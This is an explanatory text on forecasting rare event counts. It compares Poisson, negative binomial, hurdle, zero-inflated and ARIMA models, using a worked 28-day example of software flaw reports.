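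For a constant rate, the two kinds of uncertainty have simple formulas. In *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024), the variance of the forecast error is the sum of a term for the events and a term for the estimated rate. If λ is the daily rate, N the number of days observed and h the number of days in the forecast window, a pure Poisson model gives

variance = hλ + h²λ/N

For next week, the variance is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The second term is h/N times the first, so uncertainty about the rate adds 4% to the variance for a single day, 25% for a week and 100% for the total over the next four weeks. More data would shrink the second term but not the first.

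Prediction intervals from Poisson regression don't allow for the model being wrong. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* (Møller, Weedon-Fekjær and Haldorsen, 2005) used Poisson regression on Nordic cancer records up to 1987 to predict cases in 1993–97. Its 95% prediction intervals contained the actual number of cases in only 104 of 200 predictions. Coverage was 84% for the rarest cancers and 26% for the most common ones. Large counts made the intervals narrow relative to the number of cases, but didn't make past trends more likely to continue. With rare events, random variation is large enough to hide much of this error, so good coverage is weak evidence that the model is right.

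### The assumptions

Poisson regression makes three main assumptions.

Poisson regression assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the covariates are known, one day's count carries no information about another's. A blog post that prompts several days of reports breaks this assumption unless a covariate records the post. *Generalised Linear Models Driven by Latent Processes* (Barreto-Souza and Chan, 2026) studies a model where a hidden factor multiplies each day's expected count. The factor averages one but tends to stay high or low for a while. Under the paper's conditions, ordinary Poisson regression still gives coefficient estimates that approach the true values as the series grows, but its standard errors need a correction. Its forecasts also don't use the information in recent counts, which models with lagged terms can use.

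Poisson regression assumes that each day's count has a variance equal to its mean, given that day's covariates. The whole series can still have a variance above its overall mean because the rate changes with the covariates. Any excess variance that the covariates don't explain is overdispersion, which may come from events that cluster or from a missing covariate.

Poisson regression assumes that the log of the expected count is linear in the covariates, so each one-unit increase in a covariate multiplies the expected count by the same factor. If reports rise quickly during a flaw's first week and then level off, a single slope for the flaw's age will be wrong in both periods.

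### When the mean is right but the variance is wrong

The score equations contain y_t − μ_t but not the variance. If the model for the mean is correct, y_t − μ_t averages zero whatever the distribution of the counts, so the estimated coefficients still approach the right values as data accumulate. In the example, fitting the model averages the counts in each half, and an average is a good estimate of the mean even if the data aren't Poisson. Correia and colleagues note that for this reason economists use Poisson regression even on data that aren't counts.

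The usual standard errors do depend on the variance. Quasi-likelihood methods correct them by specifying only how the variance relates to the mean, without choosing a full distribution. The most common version, quasi-Poisson, assumes that the variance is φμ. In *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* (2026), the estimate of φ for N observations and p coefficients is

φ = [1/(N − p)] × Σ (y_t − μ_t)²/μ_t

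For the model with two halves, φ is 48/26 = 1.85. The coefficients stay the same, but the standard errors grow by a factor of √1.85 = 1.36. The standard error of 0.71 becomes 0.96, and the interval for the rate ratio widens to 0.15–6.6. In the malaria study, φ was 86.7, so the standard errors from plain Poisson regression should have been about nine times larger.

Robust standard errors, also called sandwich standard errors, use each day's squared error instead of assuming a single φ. In the example, the robust standard error is 0.93. With reports on only five days, neither correction is precise.

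*Linear Model and Extensions* tests robust standard errors on simulated data with 1,000 observations. When the counts were Poisson, the usual and robust standard errors of the slope were almost the same. When the counts were heavily overdispersed, the usual standard error was 0.032 and the robust one was 0.061. But robust standard errors don't correct a wrong formula for the mean. In another simulation with such a formula, Poisson regression gave a positive slope (0.12) and negative binomial regression gave a negative one (−0.35).

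The book concludes that Poisson regression with robust standard errors is enough if only the mean is of interest. That's fair for estimating a rate ratio, but a forecaster usually also wants the probability of a day with many reports. Neither correction changes the Poisson forecast, in which three or more reports still occur on about one day in 320. Quasi-Poisson has a larger variance but no formula for the probability of each count.

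*Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes the UK Health Security Agency's outbreak detection system. The system estimates the mean count with quasi-Poisson regression, then takes its alarm threshold from a negative binomial distribution, which is commonly used when counts vary more than a Poisson model allows.

### The danger of a time trend

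Using the day number t as a covariate gives log μ_t = β0 + β1t. This is a straight line on the logarithmic scale, so the expected count grows exponentially when β1 is positive. With a slope of 0.1, it grows by 10.5% a day and doubles about every week. After 14 days it has grown by a factor of e^(1.4) = 4.06, so a rate of 0.286 reports a day becomes 1.16.

Over a short record, it's hard to distinguish exponential growth from slower kinds. Møller and colleagues replaced the log link with a fifth power, μ = (β0 + β1t + …)^5, to dampen the growth in their cancer forecasts. Here are three curves that all start out growing at a rate of 0.1 a day:

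| Days ahead | Log link | Fifth power | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | × 2.0 | × 1.9 | × 1.7 |
| 14 | × 4.1 | × 3.4 | × 2.4 |
| 28 | × 16 | × 9.2 | × 3.8 |
| 60 | × 403 | × 52 | × 7.0 |

The slope is also very uncertain when events are rare. In the 28-day example, the fitted slope is 0.027 a day with a standard error of 0.044, so the 95% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.11, which includes both no growth and a slope of 0.1. For day 42, two weeks after the data end, the model predicts a mean of 0.59 reports, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 6.1. The model without a trend predicts a mean of 0.286, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.57.

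The slope is positive only because of the three reports on day 25. Without them, the slope would be −0.056, and the forecast would roughly halve every 12 days instead of rising.

Outbreak detection systems have rules to limit this problem. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2017) describes the original Farrington algorithm, which keeps a trend only if it is statistically significant, there are at least three years of past data, and the resulting forecast is below the highest past count. The example fails the first two tests. According to *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, the newer version includes a trend unless the data are very sparse. This is much safer than extending the trend in the example, because the algorithm usually has five years of weekly counts and predicts only the current week. A two-week forecast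 from the example would extend the trend by half the length of the record.

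## Negative binomial, hurdle and zero-inflated models for clustered events

Quasi-Poisson regression allows for extra variance but can't give busy days a realistic probability. To estimate that probability, a forecaster needs a full distribution whose variance can exceed its mean.

### Where overdispersion comes from

Overdispersion, a variance greater than the mean, often occurs because the event rate changes with something unrecorded. Suppose a flaw averages 0.1 reports on an ordinary day and 2 on the one day in ten when a popular newsletter mentions it. The overall mean is 0.29 reports a day, but the variance is 0.61. Adding the newsletter's dates as a covariate would remove the overdispersion.

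Events can also arrive in bursts. If people always file reports in pairs, the variance is twice the mean, even when the pairs arrive at a steady rate.

One event can also trigger others. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, gives the example of SARS, measles and smallpox, where a few "superspreaders" have an unexpectedly large influence on an outbreak. Events triggered within hours raise the same day's count, while slower ones make one day's count depend on the previous day's.

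### A Poisson distribution with a varying rate

The negative binomial model lets the rate vary at random. *On the Properties of Simulation-based Estimators in High Dimensions* (2018) traces this idea to Greenwood and Yule in 1920. The expected count on a given day is μG, where μ comes from the covariates, as in Poisson regression, and G is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance α. On a day when G is 3, reports arrive at three times the usual rate.

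Given G, the count is Poisson with mean and variance μG. The total variance is the average of the Poisson variances, which is μ, plus the variance of the changing mean, which is αμ²:

Var(Y) = μ + αμ²

This formula holds whatever distribution G has. Calculating probabilities requires a specific one, and the usual choice is the gamma distribution, because it gives an exact answer. With mean 1 and variance α, its density is

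f(g) = g^(1/α − 1) e^(−g/α) / [Γ(1/α) α^(1/α)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The probability of y events is the Poisson probability averaged over every possible multiplier:

P(y) = ∫ [e^(−μg) (μg)^y / y!] f(g) dg

The terms containing g combine into g^(y + 1/α − 1) e^(−g(μ + 1/α)), whose integral is Γ(y + 1/α) / (μ + 1/α)^(y + 1/α). Putting the constants back gives the negative binomial distribution:

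P(y) = [Γ(y + 1/α) / (y! Γ(1/α))] × [1/(1 + αμ)]^(1/α) × [αμ/(1 + αμ)]^y

The chance of no events is therefore (1 + αμ)^(−1/α), which approaches the Poisson value e^(−μ) as α approaches zero. Many books and programs report 1/α instead, calling it k or θ, so a small k or θ means strong overdispersion.

The same distribution can arise without any change in the rate. If bursts arrive at random at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, in which bursts of one report are the most common, the daily totals are exactly negative binomial. A good negative binomial fit therefore doesn't show whether the rate varied or the reports came in bursts.

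The earlier forecast for next week was also negative binomial, because it used a gamma distribution to describe uncertainty about a constant rate. That uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, but the variation described by α persists however long the record is. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (Gudavadze, 2026) includes both in a model for airline bookings. In simulations with strong overdispersion, adding the persistent variation improved the average logarithmic score from 0.552 to 0.529. With mild overdispersion, it made almost no difference.

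Negative binomial regression keeps the formula for log μ but changes the score equations. For a given α, they become

Σ x_t (y_t − μ_t) / (1 + αμ_t) = 0

The division gives days with high expected counts less influence than they have in Poisson regression. Both methods approach the same coefficients if the formula for the mean is right, but their estimates can differ widely if it's wrong. This is why the two slopes in the simulation from *Linear Model and Extensions* had opposite signs.

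### Many zeros without a special source

The method of moments estimates α by setting the variance formula equal to the observed variance. For the 28-day example, with mean m and variance s²,

α = (s² − m) / m² = (0.508 − 0.286) / 0.286² ≈ 2.7

With this α, the rate is below a tenth of its average on about a third of days and more than three times its average on about 9% of them.

| Reports in a day | Days observed | Expected under Poisson | Expected under negative binomial |
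|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 21.0 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |

The chance of three or more reports in a day rises from 0.3% to 2%, or about one day in 46. The expected number of quiet days also rises, almost to the observed 23. The same parameter produces both changes, because the mean stays at 0.286 and more quiet days must offset the higher chance of busy ones.

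This model accounts for nearly all the zeros without assuming that reports are impossible on some days. Paul Allison of Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company, advises considering a conventional negative binomial model before one with a separate source of zeros. Gudavadze similarly notes that the Poisson distribution alone produces many zeros when the mean is low.

Haslett, Parnell and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Excess Zeros in Count Data*, report a comparison by Warton (2005) covering 1,672 variables that recorded the abundance of organisms. On average, the negative binomial had a better AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, than two models with added zeros. Haslett and colleagues suggest this may be because, when the data contain extra zeros, maximum likelihood tends to raise α until the model predicts nearly enough of them, which also lengthens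 the upper tail. The same happens in the example, where maximum likelihood gives an α of 3.4, compared with the moment estimate of 2.7 and the 3.6 needed to match the 23 zeros exactly.

### Hurdle and zero-inflated models

Some zeros do have a separate source. A hurdle model uses one part for whether anything happens and another for how many events occur if something does. If p is the probability of a day with no events, the Poisson version is

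P(0) = p

P(y) = (1 − p) × [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] / (1 − e^(−λ)),  for y = 1, 2, …

The second part is a Poisson distribution with its zero removed and the other probabilities scaled up to fill the gap.

A zero-inflated model mixes days when events are impossible with days when they are possible but may not happen. If q is the probability of an impossible day, the Poisson version is

P(0) = q + (1 − q)e^(−λ)

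P(y) = (1 − q) e^(−λ) λ^y / y!,  for y = 1, 2, …

Greene (1994), in *Accounting for Excess Zeros and Sample Selection*, illustrates the mixture with the survey question "How many children do you have?" Some people who answer zero never intend to have children and others have none yet, but a researcher can't tell from the answer which group a person belongs to.

A hurdle model could describe the number of items about a flaw in each issue of a newsletter if the editor first decides whether to cover the flaw and always includes at least one item when covering it. Every zero then comes from a decision to skip the flaw. A zero-inflated model could fit if the editor searches for news about the flaw only in some weeks and may find none, because a zero could then mean either no search or no news.

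The models also differ in the data they can fit. A zero-inflated model can only add zeros to the Poisson distribution, since q can't be negative. A hurdle model can have fewer or more zeros than a Poisson model. *Transition Models for Count Data* (Berger and Tutz, 2020) notes that its variance can therefore be above or below the mean.

Without covariates, though, extra zeros alone can't distinguish the two models. Fitted to the example by maximum likelihood, both have λ = 1.03. The hurdle model has p = 0.82. The zero-inflated model has q = 0.72, which means that under this model about 20 of the 23 quiet days come from the impossible state and 3 from chance. But the two models give identical forecasts: 23.0 expected days with no reports, 2.9 with one, 1.5 with two and 0.7 with three or more.

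Even the negative binomial is hard to rule out. Its best log-likelihood is −18.5, against −18.3 for the hurdle and zero-inflated models and −20.5 for the Poisson. The zero-inflated model's variance is μ + [q/(1 − q)]μ², the same form as the negative binomial's, with 2.6 in place of α. The models differ most clearly in the tail, where the chance of five or more reports in a day is 0.3% under the negative binomial with α = 2.7 and 0.1% under the hurdle and zero-inflated models. Twenty-eight days of data are too few to show which figure is more accurate.

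Covariates can help distinguish between the models, but they also add ways to misspecify them. Haslett and colleagues analyze 270 apple shoots grown under different amounts of light and growth hormone. Only 2 of the 140 shoots given 8 hours of light failed to root, compared with 62 of the 130 given 16 hours. A hurdle model with the same probability of failure for every shoot predicts 24% failures in both groups and also gets the average number of roots wrong. Letting that probability vary with the growing conditions fixes both problems. A forecaster who knows why some periods have no events should include the cause as a covariate in the part of the model that produces zeros.

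### When a separate source of zeros is believable

Lambert (1992) introduced the zero-inflated Poisson regression model in *Zero-Inflated Poisson Regression, With an Application to Defects in Manufacturing*, using counts of soldering defects in 675 areas of printed wiring boards, each with 48 leads. No defects appeared in 81% of the areas, but the most detailed Poisson model predicted only 71%. It also predicted too few areas with nine or more defects.

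Lambert's explanation was that the manufacturing process moved between a "perfect" state, where defects were extremely rare, and an imperfect one. An earlier experiment at another factory, with older practices and different equipment, supported this. It had produced few zeros, and a Poisson model had fitted its data well. Once Lambert allowed for the perfect state, the estimated effects in the imperfect state agreed with the earlier results.

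The zero-inflated model also fitted much better than a negative binomial one, with a log-likelihood of −511 against −674. But the comparison was uneven. The negative binomial model used one random multiplier for all 27 areas of a board, so it couldn't represent extra variation between those areas. The zero-inflated model also had 17 coefficients for the probability of the perfect state. The result is good evidence for the perfect state in that factory, but it doesn't show that a negative binomial model with a separate multiplier for each area would have failed.

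Known interruptions can be treated as zero exposure, so they don't need a zero-inflated model. Gudavadze treats a cancelled flight this way because nobody could have booked it, and an analyst can do the same for a day when the collecting software was down.

### Testing for overdispersion

The simplest test reuses the sum of (y_t − μ_t)²/μ_t from the quasi-Poisson correction. In the example with a constant mean, the sum is 48. Under a Poisson model, it would be expected to be about 27, the number of days minus the one estimated coefficient.

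The standard test compares 48 with a chi-squared distribution with 27 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.8%. That approximation is poor when expected counts are this low. An exact test uses the fact that, under a constant-rate Poisson model, each of the 8 reports is equally likely to fall on any of the 28 days. The chance of a sum of at least 48 is then 2.2%, nearly three times the approximate figure. For a model with covariates, an analyst can simulate thousands of series from the fitted Poisson model and count how often the sum is at least as large as the observed one.

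A likelihood-ratio test compares the best Poisson and negative binomial fits. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 3.99, which would normally give a p-value of 4.6%. Greene points out that α = 0 lies on the boundary of the allowed values, so the usual theory doesn't apply. The common large-sample correction halves the p-value to 2.3%, close to the exact result.

Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation for the example's overdispersion. The evidence depends heavily on day 25. If one report had arrived that day instead of three, the exact p-value would have been 44%.

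A low p-value doesn't identify the cause either. A missing covariate can produce one, and Greene warns that excess zeros "can masquerade as overdispersion". A separate check for excess zeros compares the sum of the fitted daily probabilities of zero with the observed number of zeros. The negative binomial's total of 22.7 is close enough to the observed number that a special source of zeros would explain little more.

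### Why a short series estimates α badly

The estimate of α depends mainly on the busiest days, and a short series has few of them. If day 25 had one report instead of three, the moment estimate would fall from 2.7 to 0.75, and if it had six, the estimate would rise to 6.7. A 95% likelihood-based interval for α runs from about 0.03, which is almost Poisson, to about 19. Over that range, with the mean held at 0.286, the chance of three or more reports in a day varies from 0.3% to 3.6%.

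Lloyd-Smith tested maximum likelihood on simulated negative binomial data, with 10,000 datasets for each combination of mean, dispersion and sample size. Estimates from small samples tended to understate overdispersion because the samples often missed the rare high counts. When α was 1 or more, 100 observations gave accurate estimates. With 30, the typical estimate was about right, but the errors were skewed towards too little overdispersion, and with 10 the estimates were unreliable. The example's 28 days are close to the 30-observation case, but its mean of 0.286 is lower than any in the simulations, and the estimates got worse as the mean fell.

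Missing data can add to the problem. If the collecting software misses each report with the same probability, the mean falls but the true α doesn't change. But if the record leaves out some quiet days, which can easily happen when an event log has no entries for them, estimates of α are too low. Lloyd-Smith found that collecting more data didn't remove this bias.

Errors in α also affect the rest of the model. *Bayesian Estimation of Negative Binomial Parameters with Applications to RNA-Seq Data* (2015) includes samples of five where a small change to one count raised the standard error of the mean by up to 60%. Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori (2020), in *Accurate inference in negative binomial regression*, adjust the score equations to reduce the bias in α. This helps on average, but a forecaster can't use it to determine whether an unusually quiet month was typical.

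Zero-inflated models have the same difficulty. In Lambert's simulations with 25 observations, the coefficient linking a covariate to the perfect state had a true value of 2, but its estimates averaged 9,370 because a few runs produced enormous values. The estimated mean count was still within 4% of the truth on average, so a model can forecast the mean well even when its explanation of the zeros is useless.

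### When counts vary too little

Underdispersion is the opposite case, where the variance is smaller than the mean. It occurs when something spaces events out or limits their number. *Statistical modeling of patterns in annual reproductive rates* (2019) gives the example of offspring counts, which can be unusually regular because of biological limits such as the supply of ovules or parental care.

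If each of the five active days in the example had exactly one report, the mean would be 0.179 and the variance 0.152, and the moment formula would give α = −0.83. A gamma distribution can't have a negative variance, so software usually sets α to zero and returns a Poisson model. Haslett and colleagues list alternatives that allow underdispersion, including the Conway–Maxwell–Poisson distribution, in which the probability of y events is proportional to λ^y / (y!)^ν. Setting ν to 1 gives the Poisson distribution, and higher values make large counts less likely.

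Underdispersion matters less for very rare events because a whole-number count with a mean μ below 1 can't have a variance below μ(1 − μ). At a mean of 0.286, the variance can be at most 29% below the Poisson value, while overdispersion has no such limit.

### Dependence from one day to the next

In their standard forms, all these models treat the days as independent once the covariates are known. The negative binomial model draws a new multiplier each day, independently of the day before, and the zero-inflated model does the same for whether events are possible that day. The order of the days therefore doesn't affect the estimate of α, which stays at 2.7 if the 28 days are shuffled. With the parameters held fixed, the forecast for day 26 is the same whether day 25 had three reports or none.

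This can make forecasts for longer periods badly wrong. If the multiplier changes every day, the chance of seven days without a report is 0.81^7, or 23%. If one multiplier lasts the whole week, because a flaw stays in or out of the news, the chance is 50%. Each day's count has the same distribution in both cases, so a forecaster can tell them apart only by how counts on different days are related.

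## What ARIMA models assume and where they fail on small counts

ARIMA models describe how values on different days are related, which the count models described so far leave out. They suit continuous quantities such as temperatures and prices. When applied to counts, they still add, subtract and multiply past values and put a bell curve around the result. *Autoregressive intergrated moving-average (ARIMA) model* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2026) separates a stationary component, for a series with a stable long-run average, from an integrated component, for a series whose level wanders.

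### Building the model

The simplest autoregressive model, AR(1), carries over part of yesterday's distance from the average:

y_t − μ = φ(y_{t−1} − μ) + e_t

Here μ is the long-run mean, φ lies between −1 and 1, and e_t is a normal error with mean zero and variance σ². The three reports on day 25 of the 28-day example are 2.71 above the mean, so if φ were 0.5, the forecast for day 26 would be 0.286 + 0.5 × 2.71 = 1.64. The forecast for day 27 would be 0.96, and later ones would fall toward 0.286.

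A moving-average term carries over yesterday's forecast error instead:

y_t = μ + e_t + θe_{t−1}

If θ were 0.5 and the forecast for day 25 had been the mean, the forecast for day 26 would again be 1.64. The forecast for day 27 would return to the mean of 0.286, because the error on day 25 affects only the next day's forecast.

Differencing gives a series of daily changes, y′_t = y_t − y_{t−1}. The simplest model with differencing is the random walk, which forecasts that tomorrow's value will equal today's. This forecast is sensible for a share price, which has no fixed average to return to.

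*Non-seasonal ARIMA models*, from the same textbook as *Time series of counts*, combines the three parts:

y′_t = c + φ1y′_{t−1} + … + φpy′_{t−p} + θ1e_{t−1} + … + θqe_{t−q} + e_t

In ARIMA(p, d, q), p is the number of autoregressive terms, d is the number of rounds of differencing, and q is the number of moving-average terms. AR(1) is ARIMA(1, 0, 0). The seasonal terms in SARIMAX use the same point in earlier seasons, such as the same weekday last week.

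### The forecast distribution

To forecast h days ahead with an AR(1), apply its equation h times:

y_{T+h} = μ + φ^h(y_T − μ) + e_{T+h} + φe_{T+h−1} + … + φ^(h−1)e_{T+1}

The future errors average zero and are independent, so their variances add. The forecast distribution is therefore normal, with

mean = μ + φ^h(y_T − μ)

variance = σ²(1 + φ² + … + φ^(2h−2)) = σ²(1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²)

One day ahead, the mean is μ + φ(y_T − μ) and the variance is σ². Here are the forecasts made on day 25 if φ were 0.5 and the overall variance were still 0.508:

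| Days ahead | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.62 | 0.4 to 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 | −0.4 to 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.8 to 2.0 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.71 | −1.1 to 1.7 |

Hitchcock's *STAT 520* gives the forecast error variance of any ARIMA model h days ahead as σ² times a sum of squared weights. Each weight measures how much of an error remains after a given number of days. The weights shrink in an AR(1), so the variance levels off. In a random walk every weight is 1, so the variance is hσ² and grows without limit.

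### Forecasts below zero

The example gives little evidence of autocorrelation, so φ = 0 is a reasonable choice. The model then makes the same forecast every day, a normal distribution with mean 0.286 and variance 0.508. The 95% interval is 0.286 ± 1.96 × 0.713, or −1.1 to 1.7, and the model assigns a 34% probability to values below zero.

That interval contains 26 of the 28 days, or 93%, but this coverage makes the model look better calibrated than it is. Both misses, the days with two and three reports, are above the interval. The lower half of the interval covers impossible outcomes, and the upper tail is too thin. The probability of three or more reports is about one in a thousand under the ARIMA model, compared with one in 320 under the Poisson model and one in 46 under the negative binomial.

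With the estimated autocorrelation of −0.17, even the expected count can be negative. After three reports on day 25, the forecast for day 26 is 0.286 − 0.17 × 2.71 = −0.18.

ARIMA also assumes that the errors have the same variance every day, so a single burst widens every interval in both directions. If day 25 had one report, the interval would be −0.8 to 1.2. If it had 30, the interval would be −9.8 to 12.3, even for the quietest day.

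### When a spike looks like a trend

Differencing can turn a burst of reports into a downward trend. A random walk with drift adds a constant daily change, estimated as the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. Suppose the record of the flaw had started on day 9, which had two reports. Day 28 had none, so the estimated trend would be −2/19, or −0.105 reports a day, and the forecast for four weeks later would be −2.9. If the record had started on day 10, the trend would be zero. This is a realistic danger for software flaws, because a record that starts at publication can easily start on a busy day.

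Two rounds of differencing are even riskier. A model with no other terms then extends the latest change in a straight line. Day 25 had three reports and day 26 had none, so the forecast is −3 for day 27 and −6 for day 28.

Even without a trend, unnecessary differencing inflates the intervals. The difference between two unrelated values has twice the variance of one value. In the example, the daily changes have a variance of 1.19, compared with 0.508 for the counts. A random walk starting from day 28 forecasts zero reports for every future day, with these 95% intervals:

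| Day | Interval |
|---|---|
| 29 | −2.1 to 2.1 |
| 35 | −5.6 to 5.6 |
| 56 | −11.3 to 11.3 |

A moving-average term with a coefficient close to −1 can undo most of this damage, but 28 days of data are too few to estimate that coefficient well.

### Too few days to estimate the parameters

The standard error of φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where n is the number of days. In the example it is 0.19, so the 95% interval for φ runs from −0.54 to 0.19. Over that range, the forecast for day 26 varies from −1.2 to 0.8. The data can't show whether a busy day makes the next day busier or quieter.

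Prediction intervals should include this uncertainty, but most software leaves it out. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains that the usual intervals for time series cover only random errors and ignore uncertainty about the coefficients, the amount of differencing and the number of terms. Hitchcock's notes and *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter on ARIMA, both treat errors in the estimates as minor when the series is long, but neither extends this to short series.

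Prediction intervals can also be too narrow because models usually forecast new data less accurately than they fit old data (Chatfield, 1998, *Prediction Intervals*). R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods related to ARIMA, covered only 71% to 87% of later values.

An ARIMA forecast interval for a short count series can include negative values, which are impossible for counts, and still leave out much of the uncertainty about days with many events.

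### Cutting off at zero and rounding

The obvious repair is to replace negative forecasts with zero and round the rest to whole numbers. For a forecast distribution, this means moving all the probability below zero onto zero and giving each count the probability of the values that round to it. These are the results for the example with φ = 0:

| Reports in a day | Days observed | Normal, rounded to nearest | Normal, rounded up | Negative binomial |
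|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 17.3 | 9.6 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Rounding to the nearest whole number makes every forecast a possible count, but the forecast distribution still has the wrong shape. The rounded model predicts too few days with no reports and three times too many with one, and it gives almost no probability to a day with three.

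Moving the negative values up to zero also makes the mean too high, raising it from 0.286 to 0.43, because those values were balancing the high ones. Over four weeks, the forecast total rises from 8 reports to 12. The adjusted forecast has an average CRPS of 0.291, slightly worse than always forecasting zero (0.286) and clearly worse than the Poisson forecast (0.255). Discarding the negative part of the curve and scaling up the rest instead would raise the mean to 0.69, even before rounding.

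The rounding method matters a great deal. Rounding up treats 0.1 as a whole report, so it gives a quiet day a probability of only 34%. In *On PMF-Forecasting for Count Processes*, Weiß, Homburg and colleagues (2021) compared rounding up with rounding to the nearest whole number, which amounts to a half-unit adjustment, in more than 17,000 simulated scenarios. The squared distance between the true probabilities and those from a normal model was 5 to 10 times larger without the adjustment. Even with it, the normal model was clearly worse than a count model in the large majority of scenarios, especially when means were low.

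### Taking logarithms

Another fix is to fit the model to log(y + 1) and convert its forecasts back to counts. In the example, this lowers the average from 0.286 reports a day to 0.177, as shown in the section on Poisson regression. The logarithm rises more slowly as counts grow, so it shrinks busy days more than quiet ones. The average of the logarithms is therefore lower than the logarithm of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality.

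The same bias appears in large commercial datasets. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (More, 2022) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for its own devices were too low whenever the models used logarithms or square roots. This was true of neural networks, decision trees and ARIMA with covariates.

One correction assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed and multiplies the converted forecast by e^(s²/2), where s² is their variance. In the example, s² is 0.142, so the corrected forecast is e^0.163 × e^0.071 − 1 = 0.263. This is still 8% too low because the logarithms are far from normal when most counts are zero.

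A more flexible correction multiplies by the average of the exponentiated errors. Here that factor is 1.092, and the result is exactly 0.286. When the forecast is the same every day, this correction only restores the ordinary average, which can be calculated without logarithms.

A single correction factor may not fit forecasts of different sizes. More found that a single factor removed at most half of the bias. In one model, the factor needed ranged from about 1.1 to 2.5 depending on the size of the forecast. Estimating a separate factor for each range worked better, but it assumes that the past factors will still apply and needs enough data in every range, which a series with five active days can't provide.

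Correcting the mean does not fix the rest of the distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the 95% interval in the example runs from −0.57 to 0.90, which converts back to −0.4 to 1.5 reports. A third of the probability is still below zero. A logarithm can spread out skewed values, but it maps all 23 zeros to the same number, so they remain a single spike.

The choice of 1 is also arbitrary. Adding a smaller constant makes the gap between zero and one count for more:

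| Constant added before taking logarithms | Converted average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.014 |

*Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) points out that adding a very small constant before taking logs shifts the emphasis to whether the outcome is zero. How zeros are handled can change conclusions substantially. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) reanalyzes a study of bribes, some of which were zero. The original estimate, using log(1 + Y), was −3.75. Setting the zeros equal to the smallest positive bribe changed it to −2.49.

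### Modelling a running rate

In *Forecasting a point process with an ARIMA model*, Ho (2016) instead fits ARIMA to the empirical recurrence rate, the number of events so far divided by the time elapsed, and recommends this for seasonal events that come in clusters. In the example, the rate is 0.208 on day 24, 0.320 on day 25 and 0.286 on day 28. The rate never returns to zero after the first report, so a normal model fits it less badly than it fits the counts.

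Turning the forecast rate back into a count magnifies any error in it. The forecast for day 29 is 29 times the forecast rate, minus the 8 reports so far, so an error of 0.01 in the rate becomes an error of 0.29 reports, as large as the average daily count. The method is better suited to following a long-run rate than to forecasting the next day's count.

### How much accuracy the normal model loses

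Forecasters never know the correct forecast distribution for real data, so it's hard to separate errors caused by the normal assumption from other errors. Homburg and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from count processes with known formulas. In the basic process, each event has a probability α of carrying over to the next period, and new events arrive at random (the next section explains such models). The counts are Poisson, and their lag-one autocorrelation is α.

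The study gave a normal AR(1) model the same mean, variance and autocorrelation as the count process. It took the median of each model's forecast, rounded the normal model's median up to a whole number, and calculated the expected absolute error of both under the true distribution. The study estimated no parameters, so any difference in error came from the normal approximation and the rounding.

With means between 1 and 5 and an autocorrelation of 0.8, the normal model's error was 1.5 to 3 times the true model's. The ratio fell towards 1 as the mean rose, but at this autocorrelation it was still well above 1 at a mean of 10. The ratio was smaller when the autocorrelation was weaker.

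Rounding an expected count up to a whole number can more than double the forecast error. Suppose a series has a mean of 1.5, an autocorrelation of 0.8 and a latest count of 1. The expected next count is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1, which rounds up to 2. Under the true distribution, the next count has a 64% probability of being exactly 1. Forecasting 1 gives an expected absolute error of 0.40, while forecasting 2 gives 0.97, which is 2.4 times as large.

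Rounding 1.1 to the nearest whole number would have given 1 and removed the loss. The ratios of 1.5 to 3 are therefore largely due to rounding up. Homburg and colleagues rounded up because doing so had improved forecasts of high quantiles in earlier work, though it had made little difference to the median there. A forecaster who rounds to the nearest number should expect a smaller penalty on the median. The later comparison of whole distributions by Weiß and colleagues is stronger evidence against the normal model, because its result held with the better rounding.

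Homburg and colleagues also examined high quantiles, which were a harder test than the median. The 95% quantile, for example, is the smallest count with at least a 95% chance of not being exceeded. The normal model tended to overestimate this quantile, which is the more cautious error. At the 99% and 99.5% levels its estimates were more often too low, because the count distribution has a heavier upper tail. These errors shrank very slowly as the mean rose. Forecasting further ahead reduced the error in the median but hardly changed the error in the 95% quantile.

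### Overdispersion, seasons and estimated parameters

As overdispersion raised the variance from about equal to the mean to 2.4 times the mean, the normal model went from overstating the 95% quantile to understating it. This change occurred mainly at high means with negative binomial arrivals and only at low means with zero-inflated arrivals. The median was less affected, except when the mean was about 4 or lower and the autocorrelation was strong.

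One of the study's examples has a mean of 5, a variance of 20 and a latest count of 4. The true forecast has a median of 3 and a most likely count of 2. The normal forecast has a mean of 4.67, which rounds up to 5, but its most likely whole number is zero because all the probability below zero is counted as zero. A forecaster could therefore report 5 or 0 from the same model, and both would be poor forecasts.

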